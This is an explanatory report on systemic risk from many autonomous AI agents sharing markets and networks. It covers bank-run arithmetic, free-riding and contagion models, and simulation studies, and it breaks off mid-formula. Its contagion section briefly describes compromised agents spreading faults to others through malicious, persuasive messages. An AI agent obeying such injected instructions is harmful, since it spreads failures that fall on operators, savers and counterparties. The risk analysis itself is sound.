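# Who pays for stability when many autonomous AI agents share markets and infrastructure

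## What stability means here and who could pay for it

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as placing an order or sending a payment, without a person approving each step. When many agents act in one market or over one network, each changes the prices, queues and balances that the others face. The operator, the person or firm that uses an agent, keeps what the agent earns or saves. If the agents together bring down the market or network, most of the loss falls on people who had no say in setting up the agents. Economists, bank supervisors and AI researchers have begun to ask whether this arrangement leads operators to spend too little on keeping shared systems working, who covers the damage now, and who should cover it.

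*Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard, 2024) defines a bank run as many customers withdrawing deposits at the same time because they are worried about the bank's finances. In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 business customers, each with an uninsured deposit of $1 million. The bank has $100 million in cash and $950 million in loans and bonds, so it owns $50 million more than it owes. If it has to sell the loans and bonds quickly, it must accept a 20% discount. Each customer has given an AI agent access to its account and told the agent to keep the money safe. One morning the bank reports a loss on its bonds, and every agent reads the report within seconds.

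Up to 300 customers can leave without breaking this bank. If 400 leave, the bank pays out all its cash, sells $375 million of assets to raise the other $300 million, and ends with $575 million against $600 million of remaining deposits. If it then has to sell the rest at the same discount, the 600 customers who stayed get about 77 cents on the dollar and lose about $233,000 each. Moving the money costs a customer perhaps one day's interest, about $110 at 4% a year. An agent therefore serves its customer's interest by withdrawing once it puts the chance of such a run above roughly one in 2,000. When all the agents reason this way, the bank fails within minutes, even though it could have repaid everyone with time.

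Once the first hundred withdrawals have used up the cash, each further $1 million withdrawn costs the bank $1.25 million of assets. The $250,000 loss falls first on the bank's owners and then on the customers who stayed. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The bank's survival would have benefited all its customers and borrowers, whether or not they had helped secure it, and one customer's benefit would not have reduced another's. A good with those two features is a public good. Systemic stability, the ability of a shared market or network to keep working when some of its participants fail or act badly, is a public good on a larger scale. The collapse is a collective harm, because many agents caused it together and no single withdrawal would have.

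People using phones have already come close to this. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day, a quarter of the bank's deposits according to Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026). A run by AI agents is still a projection. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that consumers and merchants were using agents mainly for recommendations, with humans executing the transactions.

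### Three failures that look alike from outside

Who might reasonably pay for a failure depends on who could have prevented it, which in turn depends on what caused it. A customer who cannot reach an account sees the same error message whatever the cause.

A single faulty agent can cause a loss by misreading a statement and sending money to the wrong account, or by paying too much for eggs, as one prototype did according to the 2025 essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own name, estimates such losses by adapting a method banks have long used for credit risk. Expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times the "blast radius", or how much lies within the agent's reach. If an agent misdirects one payment in 10,000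 and half the sum is lost each time, the expected harm on a $1 million payment is $50. The operator bears most of that loss and will be more careful next time.

In the invented bank, by contrast, every agent is sound, but their actions combine badly. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call a system's behaviour emergent when nobody can deduce it from the individual components. The bank case is somewhat milder, since an analyst with the balance sheet could foresee the run, but nobody could find it by testing one agent alone. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested fifteen agents together, each using a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots and most new agents. Over twelve rounds, the agents decided whether to withdraw deposits from a simulated bank that would survive if they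 stayed. No prompt told any of them to destabilise the bank, but 77% of the episodes ended in failure.

The remaining possibility is that a component all the agents depend on fails. Breeden's example is the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, a security patch that disrupted the firms that installed it. For agents, the component might be a data feed, a cloud provider or the model they run on. The company that builds the model is the developer. Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as a shock to the whole fleet, and adding more agents on the same model does not dilute it.

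Some thought experiments separate the cases. If replacing one agent would have prevented the loss, that agent was at fault. If agents on a different model or provider kept working while the rest stopped, the shared component probably caused the loss. If each agent passes its own tests and removing any one of them changes nothing, the harm comes from the combination. These causes can also mix. Agents on one model may react to the same bad news at the same moment because they are copies, even though nothing is broken. The developer has then shipped a working product, but its popularity has made such a run more likely.

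### Who can pay, and when

Five groups can bear the cost of instability or of preventing it, and they can pay before, during or after a failure.

| Payer | Before: precautions | During: halts | After: compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Testing, more cautious settings | No access to its money or its trades | Damages or a levy |
| Developer | Tests of many copies together, staged updates | Revenue lost when it switches a model off | Damages, repair of the model |
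| Owner of the market or network | Monitoring, spare capacity | Fees lost while trading or payments stop | Refunds, rebuilding |
| Trading partners and customers | Idle cash against sudden withdrawals | Late payments, unfinished trades | Losses that nobody reimburses |
| Taxpayers | Supervision, research | Emergency lending | Rescues and guarantees |

In the invented bank example, the agents' trading partners include the bank, its owners, its borrowers and the customers who stayed. They bear the loss unless a rule shifts it to another group. Even then, the group that the law charges may not be the one that finally pays. A developer may recover a charge through its subscription price, and an exchange through its fees, so that operators and then their customers bear part of it.

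Finance has arrangements for before, during and after a failure. Breeden mentions stress simulations in which market participants react over several rounds to what the others have done, and she asks whether markets need guardrails for faulty AI models. These could be modelled on circuit breakers, which automatically pause or limit trading when prices move too far, or on kill switches, which stop one agent, one firm's agents or a whole class of them. After a failure, there is deposit insurance, as well as debt that authorities can write down or convert so that a large firm keeps operating at its creditors' expense. Breeden finds less in place for a cyber attack or a failed patch. She raises the possibility that key firms should have to keep completely separate backup systems, or that one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine's banks have arranged to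 do since 2022. Either would shift spending from after an incident to the years before it.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that when harm is irreversible, spending on detection and reversal cannot replace spending on prevention, because only prevention acts early enough to lower the risk. But their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which is already much of the conclusion. The argument is partly right for the bank, since authorities can reverse a transfer between accounts but cannot easily undo a forced sale of bonds to a buyer who has moved on.

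Fu and colleagues give a small illustration of who gains when someone pays for stability. In one arrangement, the central player (a bank in one simulated setting, with counterparts in two others) paid agents to promise not to leave. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' payoff rose from 0.40 to 0.69, while the central player's stayed at about 0.35. When agents made unpaid commitments instead, the central player's payoff rose to 0.62 or 0.67, depending on who organised them. Stability appears to come at nobody's expense here partly because the simulation software enforced every promise and certified every disclosure free of charge. Outside a simulation, someone has to fund that work.

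### What research on many agents adds

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report, is the widest survey of such problems. It sorts failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal get in each other's way), conflict (agents with different goals end up worse off than they need to be) and collusion (agents cooperate where people want them to compete). It also lists seven risk factors, of which "destabilising dynamics" is the closest to a bank run. To describe these dynamics, the report models a population of agents as a set of equations for how variables change over time. The variables are the agents' actions and the state of the environment, plus the agents' strategies if they learn.

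Such a system can become unstable in several ways. In a feedback loop, outputs return as inputs. Withdrawals force sales, sales weaken the bank, and the weaker bank prompts more withdrawals. In a phase transition, a small change moves the whole system into a different state, as the 301st departure does in the invented bank. Learning agents can also cycle without settling, or behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences lead to very different outcomes. In theoretical work, chaos becomes more common as the number of agents grows. Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems when they wrote, and they say that research on these dynamics has mostly used small abstract games with simple learners. They also say that most of the risks they list had not yet emerged.

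Better individual agents would not necessarily help. In the case of the bank, a more intelligent agent would have left sooner. Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable agents, each faithful to its own user, can together produce disastrous outcomes. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) similarly argues that the systemic effect in finance depends on the agents' architecture, coupling and governance as well as on the intelligence of the models.

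Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect agents to cut the cost of searching and trading, but also to choose imperfectly on people's behalf, because no one can write down every preference in advance. These mistakes don't distort market prices if each buyer is too small to move the price and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But when many firms use the same agent, it errs in the same direction in all of them, so the mistakes don't cancel out. They add that economists' models of cascading failure begin with a full description of how participants learn and choose, which nobody has for agents built on language models.

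The two works largely agree on responsibility, but Gillian Hadfield co-wrote both, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Hammond and colleagues separate two legal problems. First, liability often requires that someone failed to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or ought to have expected it, perhaps neither is liable. Second, even if each agent has a responsible person behind it, a court must divide one loss among many people. For the second problem, they point to joint and several liability, under which the victim can recover the whole sum from any one of the wrongdoers. But that doctrine applies only where there are wrongdoers, and in the invented bank each of the 1,000 customers had a right to withdraw.

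Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to ensure that someone is accountable for what an agent does. The law could require every agent that enters a contract to have a registered person or firm accountable for all the agent's actions. They object that few legal systems hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control, and that an instruction as loose as "go make $1 million" leaves the limits of the agent's authority unclear. Alternatively, the law could make an agent a legal person, like a corporation, with its own assets that a court could seize. The agent's trading partners would bear any loss beyond those assets, so an operator could pay less by giving its agent little money.

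Blurred responsibility also affects what people buy before anything goes wrong. Many of these risks are collective action problems, in which each party does best by leaving the effort to others, so Hammond and colleagues expect private firms to do too little about them. They predict that firms will build communication protocols, which make agents more useful and bring in revenue, but will provide too little incident reporting and monitoring. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a similar split in the market for advice, where consultancies sell organisations protection against attacks and against their own agents going rogue, while system-wide prevention depends on governments that have yet to act. In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* still described existing governance frameworks as unequipped for system-wide risks.

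### What each kind of evidence can establish

Economic theory can show that an incentive points the wrong way, and under which assumptions, but it can't show how large the effect is without measured inputs. Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative and calibration to real deployments as the central open problem. Network models are similarly limited because the modeller must specify who depends on whom before tracing how a failure spreads, and for AI agents those links are mostly guesses.

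Researchers can rerun the same crisis under different rules in a simulated market, which no supervisor can do in a real one. The results are more useful for ranking arrangements than for forecasting. The 77% failure rate that Fu and colleagues report comes from 35 episodes, with one model playing every depositor in each, and they set the bank's finances so that the outcome would depend on the agents' choices. Results also depend on the type of agent. Researchers at the European Central Bank had two kinds of agent decide whether to pull money out of an investment fund. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that agents using Q-learning, an older method of learning by trial and error, showed extreme run-like behaviour, while language models did this less often but behaved unpredictably. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) proposes a sensible standard,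 that a simulation should bear on a decision and be refutable by data, even if it doesn't describe the world perfectly.

Reconstructions of past crashes show actual losses and who bore them, but they cover few events and mostly concern trading programs much simpler than today's agents. In the best-known case, the "flash crash" of May 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed algorithms worsened the fall but did not cause it.

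Measurements of live markets and networks can show how many agents are active and how similarly they behave, but not what would happen in a crisis that has not yet occurred. The use being measured is also still light. In June 2026, Breeden reported that trading firms were mostly giving autonomous AI lower-risk tasks such as research. The evidence on remedies is older and stronger, because exchanges have halted trading and insurers have pooled losses for decades. How well it applies to AI agents depends on speed and on whether anyone can tell whose agent did what.

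## Economic models of why each operator spends too little

Because stability is a public good, each operator has a reason to leave the spending to others. How far they underspend depends on how their efforts combine. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) analyzes three ways efforts can combine in computer systems. The three come from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who described them for public goods in general in 1983.

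In the total-effort case, only the sum of everyone's effort matters, as when a city's defence depends on the strength of one wall that everybody helps to build. Watching a market for odd behaviour is roughly like this, because each operator's reports add to what the others know. The participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the rest free ride, benefiting without contributing. Another participant may be able to do the work at lower cost. Suppose an exchange would lose 50 in a failure and pays 2 for each unit of effort, while a trading firm would lose 10 and pays 1. The exchange does all the work because its ratio is 25 and the firm's is 10, even though the firm could do the same work for half the cost.

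In the weakest-link case, security depends on the lowest effort, as when attackers climb a wall at its lowest point. A payment network is a weakest-link case if one careless operator's stolen password lets an intruder reach everyone. No operator gains by spending more than the one that spends least, so they all spend little, matching the operator with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. In the best-shot case, security depends on the highest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters. If thousands of agents run on a model with a flaw, one good repair protects them all, and only the operator with the highest ratio of benefit to cost pays for it.

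Laboratory subjects behave broadly this way. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games. They also note that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts, so the calculations below are better read as tendencies than as forecasts.

### A hundred operators in one market

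In the total-effort case, each of N operators gains v if the market does not fail. The chance of failure is e^(−X), where X is the operators' total effort, so every additional 2.3 units of effort cut that chance to about a tenth of its previous value. Each unit of effort costs c.

A small increase in effort lowers the chance of failure by e^(−X) per unit. The operator paying for it values that reduction at v × e^(−X) per unit and stops adding effort when this value falls to c, which happens when the chance of failure is c/v. Someone who counted all N operators' gains would value the same reduction at N × v × e^(−X) per unit and continue until the chance of failure was c/(Nv).

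With 100 operators, v = 10 and c = 1, unaided operators spend a total of 2.3 on precautions, which leaves a 10% chance of failure. The efficient total is 6.9, which lowers that chance to 0.1%. Unaided operators therefore spend 4.6 less on precautions, but their expected losses are 99 higher. The total cost, including both precautions and expected losses, is about 102 in the unaided case and 8 in the efficient one.

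| Operators | Chance of failure, unaided | Chance of failure, efficient | Total cost, unaided | Total cost, efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.1% | 102.3 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% | 1,002.3 | 10.2 |

The unaided chance of failure is the same in every row because the other operators have already reduced it to the level at which a newcomer would stop spending. Varian proves this for identical participants without assuming the failure curve used here. Higher stakes don't close the gap either, at least with this curve. If each of the 100 operators stood to lose 1,000 instead of 10, they would reduce the chance of failure to 0.1%, but their combined expected losses would still be 100, compared with 1 at the efficient level.

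The risk of failure can be higher when one operator decides first. Suppose one operator has 20 at stake and another has 10. If they decide at the same time, the larger one spends 3.0 and the chance of failure is 5%. If the larger one can commit first to spending nothing, the smaller one will spend 2.3 to protect itself, and the chance of failure will be 10%. The larger operator still prefers this, because its expected gain is 18, compared with 16 if it spends the 3.0 itself. A big firm that launches its agents early and leaves the monitoring to later entrants would be doing this.

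In the weakest-link case, 100 identical operators can settle at the efficient level of 2.3 units of effort each, because none gains by changing its effort alone. They can also settle at zero effort for the same reason. The efficient outcome also depends heavily on the operators being identical. If one operator pays 5 per unit of effort instead of 1, it stops adding effort once the chance of failure falls to 50%, and the other 99 have no reason to do more. The efficient chance of failure would be about 10.4%. A payment of roughly 4 would be enough to get the high-cost operator to that level. The others would gain more than 230 in total but only about 2.4 each, so none would make the payment alone. The more operators a market has, the more likely it is to include one with such high costs.

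### Careless neighbours

The models so far assume that, for a given overall chance of failure, an operator's precautions are worth the same to it whether or not its neighbours are careful. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) drops that assumption. Its main example is airline baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag transferred from another airline, so Pan Am's own screening at check-in could not have stopped it. The paper's version for computer networks, where one compromised machine can endanger all the others, is closer to the case of agents that share access to the same systems.

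Suppose an operator's own agents will cause it a loss L with probability p, and a precaution would eliminate that risk. Each unprotected neighbour can also cause the loss, with probability q. The first loss ruins the operator, so a second adds nothing. The precaution therefore helps only if no neighbour causes the loss. With k unprotected neighbours, the chance of that is (1−q)^k, so the precaution is worth pL(1−q)^k.

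Suppose an operator's expected loss from its own faults (pL) is 200, the chance that an unprotected neighbour passes on a fault (q) is 0.1, and the precaution costs 150. The precaution is worth 180 to an operator with one unprotected neighbour, so the operator buys it. With five such neighbours it is worth 118, so the operator doesn't, and with fifty it is worth about 1. In the airline version, where a dangerous bag can reach only one other carrier, the precaution is still worth about 181 with fifty unprotected neighbours. Which version fits AI agents depends on how many operators one fault can reach. A misdirected payment hurts one recipient, whereas a stolen credential for a shared ledger might hurt everyone on it.

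When six such operators share a network, two situations are stable. If none has bought the precaution, none will, because with five unprotected neighbours each operator values it at less than its cost of 150. If all six have bought it, each values it at 200 and will keep it. With L at 1,000 and p at 0.2, each operator has an expected loss of about 528 when nobody buys the precaution, but pays only 150 when everyone does.

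Tipping is the move from one to the other. If someone persuades or pays three of the six to protect themselves, the remaining three each have only two unprotected neighbours, so the precaution is worth 162 to them and they buy it themselves. Two converts would not be enough, because the other four would still value it at only 146. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, a later and more general paper of the same name, proved that the smallest group able to tip a system is also the cheapest to recruit. If agents' precautions work like this, a supervisor could concentrate on a few operators, and the others would then protect themselves out of self-interest.

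In Nagaraj and Lee's model of institutions that use AI agents, each firm already plays the strategy that is best for it whatever its neighbours do. Persuading its neighbours to do more would not change its choice, so "there is no better equilibrium to tip to". A firm guards against the harm its failures cause to itself, including harm that spreads through the network and returns, but ignores the harm that stays with others. If a firm's failures can reach ten others, hitting each a tenth as hard as the firm itself, and none of that harm returns, the firm causes as much harm outside as inside and buys half the efficient amount of prevention. The gap closes only if somebody cuts the links between firms or makes firms do more, for instance by imposing a minimum standard or a corrective charge.

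The two models differ because they treat a second loss differently. Kunreuther and Heal assume that one disaster is as bad as several. Without that assumption, the precaution in the six-operator network would be worth 200 however careless the neighbours were, and tipping would disappear. Nagaraj and Lee add up the harm from every source. A bank can fail only once, so the tipping model seems to fit the kind of run described earlier better. Nagaraj and Lee's model is more realistic for an operator that loses a modest sum in each of many incidents. In that case, a campaign to recruit a few prominent firms would have little effect beyond those firms.

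### Safe separately, exposed together

All these models measure carefulness on a single scale, so more of it is always better for others. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, studied a case where steps a bank takes to protect itself can make the system more fragile. A bank that spreads its money over several assets lowers its own chance of failing. But if many banks spread their money in the same way, they hold nearly the same portfolio, which can raise the chance that several fail together.

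Suppose there are two banks and two assets, and each bank fails if it loses 25% or more of its portfolio. Each asset independently has an 8% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 60%. If each bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability 10%, and both fail with probability 1%. If each bank instead puts half its money in each asset, it survives a 30% loss in one asset but fails if one asset loses 60% or both lose value. Its chance of failing drops to 4.6%. But the banks now hold the same portfolio, so they always fail together, and the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 4.6%.

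Neither bank has been careless, and a supervisor who examined them one at a time would approve of both. In this example, separate portfolios are better for society if losing both banks costs more than five times as much as losing one. That can easily be true, since a surviving bank can take over a failed bank's customers and loans.

For operators of AI agents, the assets might be the models they use. An operator that divides its work between two leading models is less exposed to a fault in either, but if its competitors choose the same two, a serious enough failure in one model can stop all of them. Using a less popular model would help the others more than it helped the operator. This underprovision is harder to correct than inadequate testing, because the operator may already be spending plenty on safety, but not on what would most help the others.

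### Do AI agents free ride?

The economic models assume that whoever decides how much to contribute acts in its own financial interest. If operators leave such decisions to agents built on language models, the agents may be more or less generous than this. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each in every round and let them pay into a common pot, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4. Those language models are now old, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that a model's provider explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size or reasoning ability does. Four Anthropic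 models cooperated about 70% of the time, two small OpenAI models 6% or less, and people around 37%.

Models also differ from people, whose contributions usually fade as a game goes on. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found this decline in only one of eleven models, while seven ended the game contributing more than they had at the start.

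In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players with 40 units each had to collect 120 together over ten rounds or risk losing everything they had kept. Four of five production models contributed about a sixth of the target at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing gained them nothing. They seem to have been splitting the target equally out of habit, and most of them contributed less at zero risk when told that only their own payoff mattered. Such cooperation may therefore be unreliable in shared markets, because an operator that wants its agents to free ride can probably instruct them to.

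An operator might also end up with an agent that contributes little without asking for one. Within a group in this game, whoever contributes less earns more, provided the catastrophe is not certain. Huynh and colleagues calculated what would happen if players kept copying whichever model earned most. In a population of six, the model that contributed least took over and groups failed more often. With thirty players mixing at random, a model that contributed exactly its fair share won at moderate and high risk. Operators that pick agents by comparing returns inside one market are more like the population of six, so the agents' present generosity is weak evidence that stability will pay for itself.

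### When a platform owner will pay

The hundred-operator example leaves out the market's owner. Markets usually have one, and an owner who earns fees only while the market works has a reason to keep it working. Suppose the owner takes 5% of the operators' gains, or 50. It then has more at stake than any single operator, so it does all the work, until the chance of failure is down to 2%. Total cost falls from 102 to 24. With a 30% share, the chance of failure would be about 0.3% and the total cost 9, close to the efficient 8. In the weakest-link case, the owner's effort can't replace a careless operator's, but the owner can refuse to admit operators that skip the precaution. Kunreuther and Heal suggest something similar for airlines, whose trade association could require its members to screen all bags and to turn away transfers from airlines that don't.

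The objection is reasonable for a single platform if its owner collects a large share of the platform's value and its failures mainly hurt the people who pay its fees. It can also hold when platforms compete. Suppose ten platforms serve ten operators each, and a failure on one doesn't affect the others. Cutting the chance of failure from 10% to 1% is worth 0.9 to each operator, or 9 per platform, and costs 2.3 in extra effort. A platform could raise its fees to cover the effort and still attract customers, provided they could see that it was safer. When failures are rare, customers often can't see this, because careless and careful platforms may both run smoothly for years.

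Spillovers between platforms weaken the argument more. If the ten platforms trade the same assets, so that a collapse on one stops them all, each owner has only 5 at stake at the 5% fee, which is less than a single operator has. The owners then free ride like everyone else, and the chance of failure returns to about 10%. Spillovers also weaken admission rules, because an operator turned away by one platform can join another and cause the same trouble from there.

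*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) similarly argues that AI developers who slow down, limit deployment or keep capacity on standby bear the costs of robustness, and that companies will resist real constraints unless their competitors face them too. Official guidance has not yet settled who should act first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists both system-wide safety controls and testing across deployments with common models or tools as "shared responsibilities" of developers and deployers. In Varian's total-effort case, a shared responsibility falls to the party with the most to lose, which does only as much as serves its own interests.

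### When groups can govern themselves

Groups sometimes manage shared resources without an owner. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied irrigation districts, inshore fisheries, alpine pastures and forests whose users had made and enforced their own rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that many of these arrangements lasted for centuries. In her 1990 book, Ostrom identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share. The principles listed in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) include clear boundaries around the resource and its users, rules suited to local conditions, monitoring, and penalties that grow with the offence.

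Keeping a market stable is more like maintaining an irrigation channel than sharing a fishery, where a fish that one person catches is gone for the rest. Every farmer needs the channel, but each would prefer the neighbours to repair it. By this comparison, self-government should work best among a limited number of operators who know one another, expect to deal again and can see who is shirking. The member firms of an exchange or a payment network might meet these conditions.

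Open networks of agents probably lack some of the conditions that helped Ostrom's communities manage shared resources. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that operators can copy and replace agents or run them under changing identities. This weakens reputation and makes penalties hard to enforce, because an expelled agent can soon return under a new identity. Törnberg proposes holding identifiable people or organisations accountable and making access to the shared benefit depend on contributing to it. *Governance by Design* (2026) adds that a population of agents from many sources cannot assume the stable shared values that Ostrom's communities had.

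Enforcement also has a free-rider problem, because whoever punishes a shirker uses its own resources and everyone benefits. In an experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, players could spend tokens to punish or reward one another. People in the human version punished more often than they rewarded, while every model tested rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o never punished. Rules work better when the environment enforces them at no expense to the players. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), one dominant agent played by GPT-5 emptied a shared pool within two to four rounds when it could take without limit, but the pool lasted all twelve rounds when the agent's take had a fixed cap.

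In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a simulated fishery, proposed laws as short computer programs, and voted on them. When fish were plentiful, law-making raised the share of runs in which no agent starved from 52.5% to 75%, though the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five, the share was 2.5% with laws and zero without. The agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, but voted the proposals down. Starting the group with a stocked treasury raised the share to 27.5%, mostly because the agents voted to distribute it and kept everyone in the group. Self-government therefore helped least when fish were scarce, which is when a market would need it most, and the group did better when it started with money set aside.

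Like the owner's reply, Ostrom's fails when risks spill beyond the group, even if the group is well run. The members of one exchange can monitor and fine each other over the risks they create for that exchange. But they have no authority over an operator on a rival exchange whose agents sell the same assets, and they have little reason to spend their own money protecting the rival's customers.

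## Models of how failure spreads between agents

Operators on separate platforms can harm one another even if they never deal directly. Contagion, the spread of failure from one participant to others, can travel through unpaid debts, the prices of assets that several participants own, or technology they share, and who pays depends largely on the route.

### Unpaid debts

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, worked out what each firm pays when many firms owe one another money and some cannot pay in full. In their model, a firm never pays more than it has, and its owners get nothing until it has paid its debts. If it cannot pay everyone, its creditors share what it has in proportion to what it owes each of them.

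Suppose A owes B 10 and has 4, while B owes C 10 and has 5 of its own. A pays its 4. B then has 9 and pays all of it, so C receives 9 instead of 10.

Suppose A owes B 10 and B owes C 10. A has 12 until its AI agent loses 8 on a bad trade, which leaves A 6 short of what it owes B. A's capital (what it owns minus what it owes) was 2, so its owners bear only 2 of the agent's loss. B had 5 in cash as well as its claim on A, so its capital was 5. That capital absorbs 5 of the missing 6, and B's owners lose their whole stake. C, which may never have heard of A, loses the remaining 1.

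If B had held 1 more in cash, C would have lost nothing. But B's owners would have lost that 1 too, so the extra cash would have helped only C.

Payments are harder to work out when debts run in a circle, because what each firm can pay depends on what it receives. Eisenberg and Noe's algorithm starts by assuming that everyone pays in full, finds the firms that could not, and recalculates until no new firm defaults. They proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and is unique under mild conditions. It is not unique if, for example, two firms owe each other 10 and neither has any cash, because both could pay 10 or both could pay nothing.

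In the model, losses only move from one firm to another, whereas real defaults also destroy value through legal costs and hurried sales. Agents that pay in advance create no debts, so losses spread this way mainly where agents buy on credit or their operators have borrowed.

### The shape of the network

In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts published a model of cascades in which each member of a network changes its state once a set share of its neighbours have changed theirs. The economists Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia applied a similar idea to banks in 2010. Suppose loans to other banks make up 20% of a bank's assets, split evenly among the borrowers, and its capital equals 4% of its assets. Suppose also that loans to a failed bank are worthless. If the bank has four borrowers and one fails, it loses 5% of its assets and fails too. If it has ten borrowers, it loses 2% with each failure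 and fails only after the third.

In both models, cascades die out in very sparse networks because there are too few links to spread failures, and in very dense ones because no single failure does enough damage to cause another. Just below the density at which cascades stop, they are rare but can reach almost every agent, so years without trouble are weak evidence that such a network is safe.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, showed that dense links absorb small shocks but spread large ones. In their model, banks owe money to one another and to depositors and other outsiders, who are paid first. A simplified example has six banks, each with 21 in outside assets and 20 in deposits. Each has also borrowed 10 from other banks and lent them 10, so its capital is 1. Either every bank borrows equally from the five others, or the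 banks form two separate groups of three. One bank then loses either 5 or 15 of its outside assets.

| Loss at one bank | Links | Banks that fail | Paid by banks' owners | Paid by depositors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All six banks | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Two groups of three | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | All six banks | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 15 | Two groups of three | 3 | 3 | 12 |

A loss of 5 is less than the six banks' combined capital, so the others can absorb it if all six are linked. A loss of 15 is more than their combined capital, so all six fail if they are linked. Separating the groups saves three banks, but the first bank's depositors lose 12 instead of 9. If the deposits are insured, the insurer pays the difference. A rule that cuts links between operators would similarly protect some of them by leaving more of the loss with the failed operator's customers.

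In a working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues found that banks consider how their failure would affect their direct creditors, but not the rest of the network. In the earlier chain, B could charge A a higher interest rate for using a risky agent, but C couldn't because it has no contract with A.

Faults can also spread between AI agents that owe each other no money, for example when a compromised agent sends others malicious instructions. Nagaraj and Lee model this as a network with random links. If each agent is linked to c others on average, and each link passes on the fault with probability q, each failure causes about cq more. The outbreak dies out if cq is below 1, but if cq is above 1, it can reach a large share S of all agents, where S = 1 − e^(−cqS). When cq is 1.2, S is about 31%.

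In this model, failures spread through persuasive messages as well as technical links. If each failure causes 0.8 further failures through technical links and 0.4 through persuasive messages, neither route alone could sustain a large outbreak, but the two together can. An operator that has secured its software connections may therefore still be in a network where faults spread widely. Dividing the agents into ten isolated blocks limits an outbreak that starts in one place to about 3% of them, but an attacker who starts one in every block can still reach 31%. If the blocks separate only the software and agents can still message one another across blocks, the 3% limit may not hold even for a single outbreak.

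### Forced sales

Operators can also harm one another by owning the same assets. Suppose ten groups of savers hold the same shares, and each group's agents sell once the price has fallen by a set amount. The first group's limit is 3%, the second's is 4%, and so on up to 12%. Bad news takes 3% off the price, so the first group sells. If each group's selling lowers the price by another 0.8 percentage points, the fall stops at 3.8%. With 1.2 points instead, the fall reaches 4.2%, which triggers the second group, then the third, and so on until all ten have sold and the price is down 15%.

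Similar agents make this worse. If all ten groups have the same 3% limit, they all sell at once, and the price falls 11% even when each group's selling moves it by only 0.8 points. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models this kind of feedback among agents that advise ordinary savers and run on a few language models. The agents use the same market data and risk models, their orders move prices, and the new prices feed into their risk checks. The savers have not borrowed to invest, and the shared model makes their agents act alike even when their holdings differ and no regulation forces everyone to sell.

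Savers whose agents sold at the bottom lose money, and so does anyone who has to sell that week for other reasons, such as a retired person living off investments. Investors who can wait have no lasting loss if the price recovers, and buyers with spare cash gain. Those who lost money would struggle to claim compensation, since every sale was lawful and at the market price.

### Many agents, few independent opinions

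Failure can spread from one agent to another through debts or forced sales. Many agents can also fail at once if they depend on the same model, data or provider, which is called common exposure.

Suppose N agents each make errors with variance s², a measure of how widely the errors are spread. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average error is the sum of N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of rs², divided by N². This simplifies to

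s²[r + (1 − r)/N].

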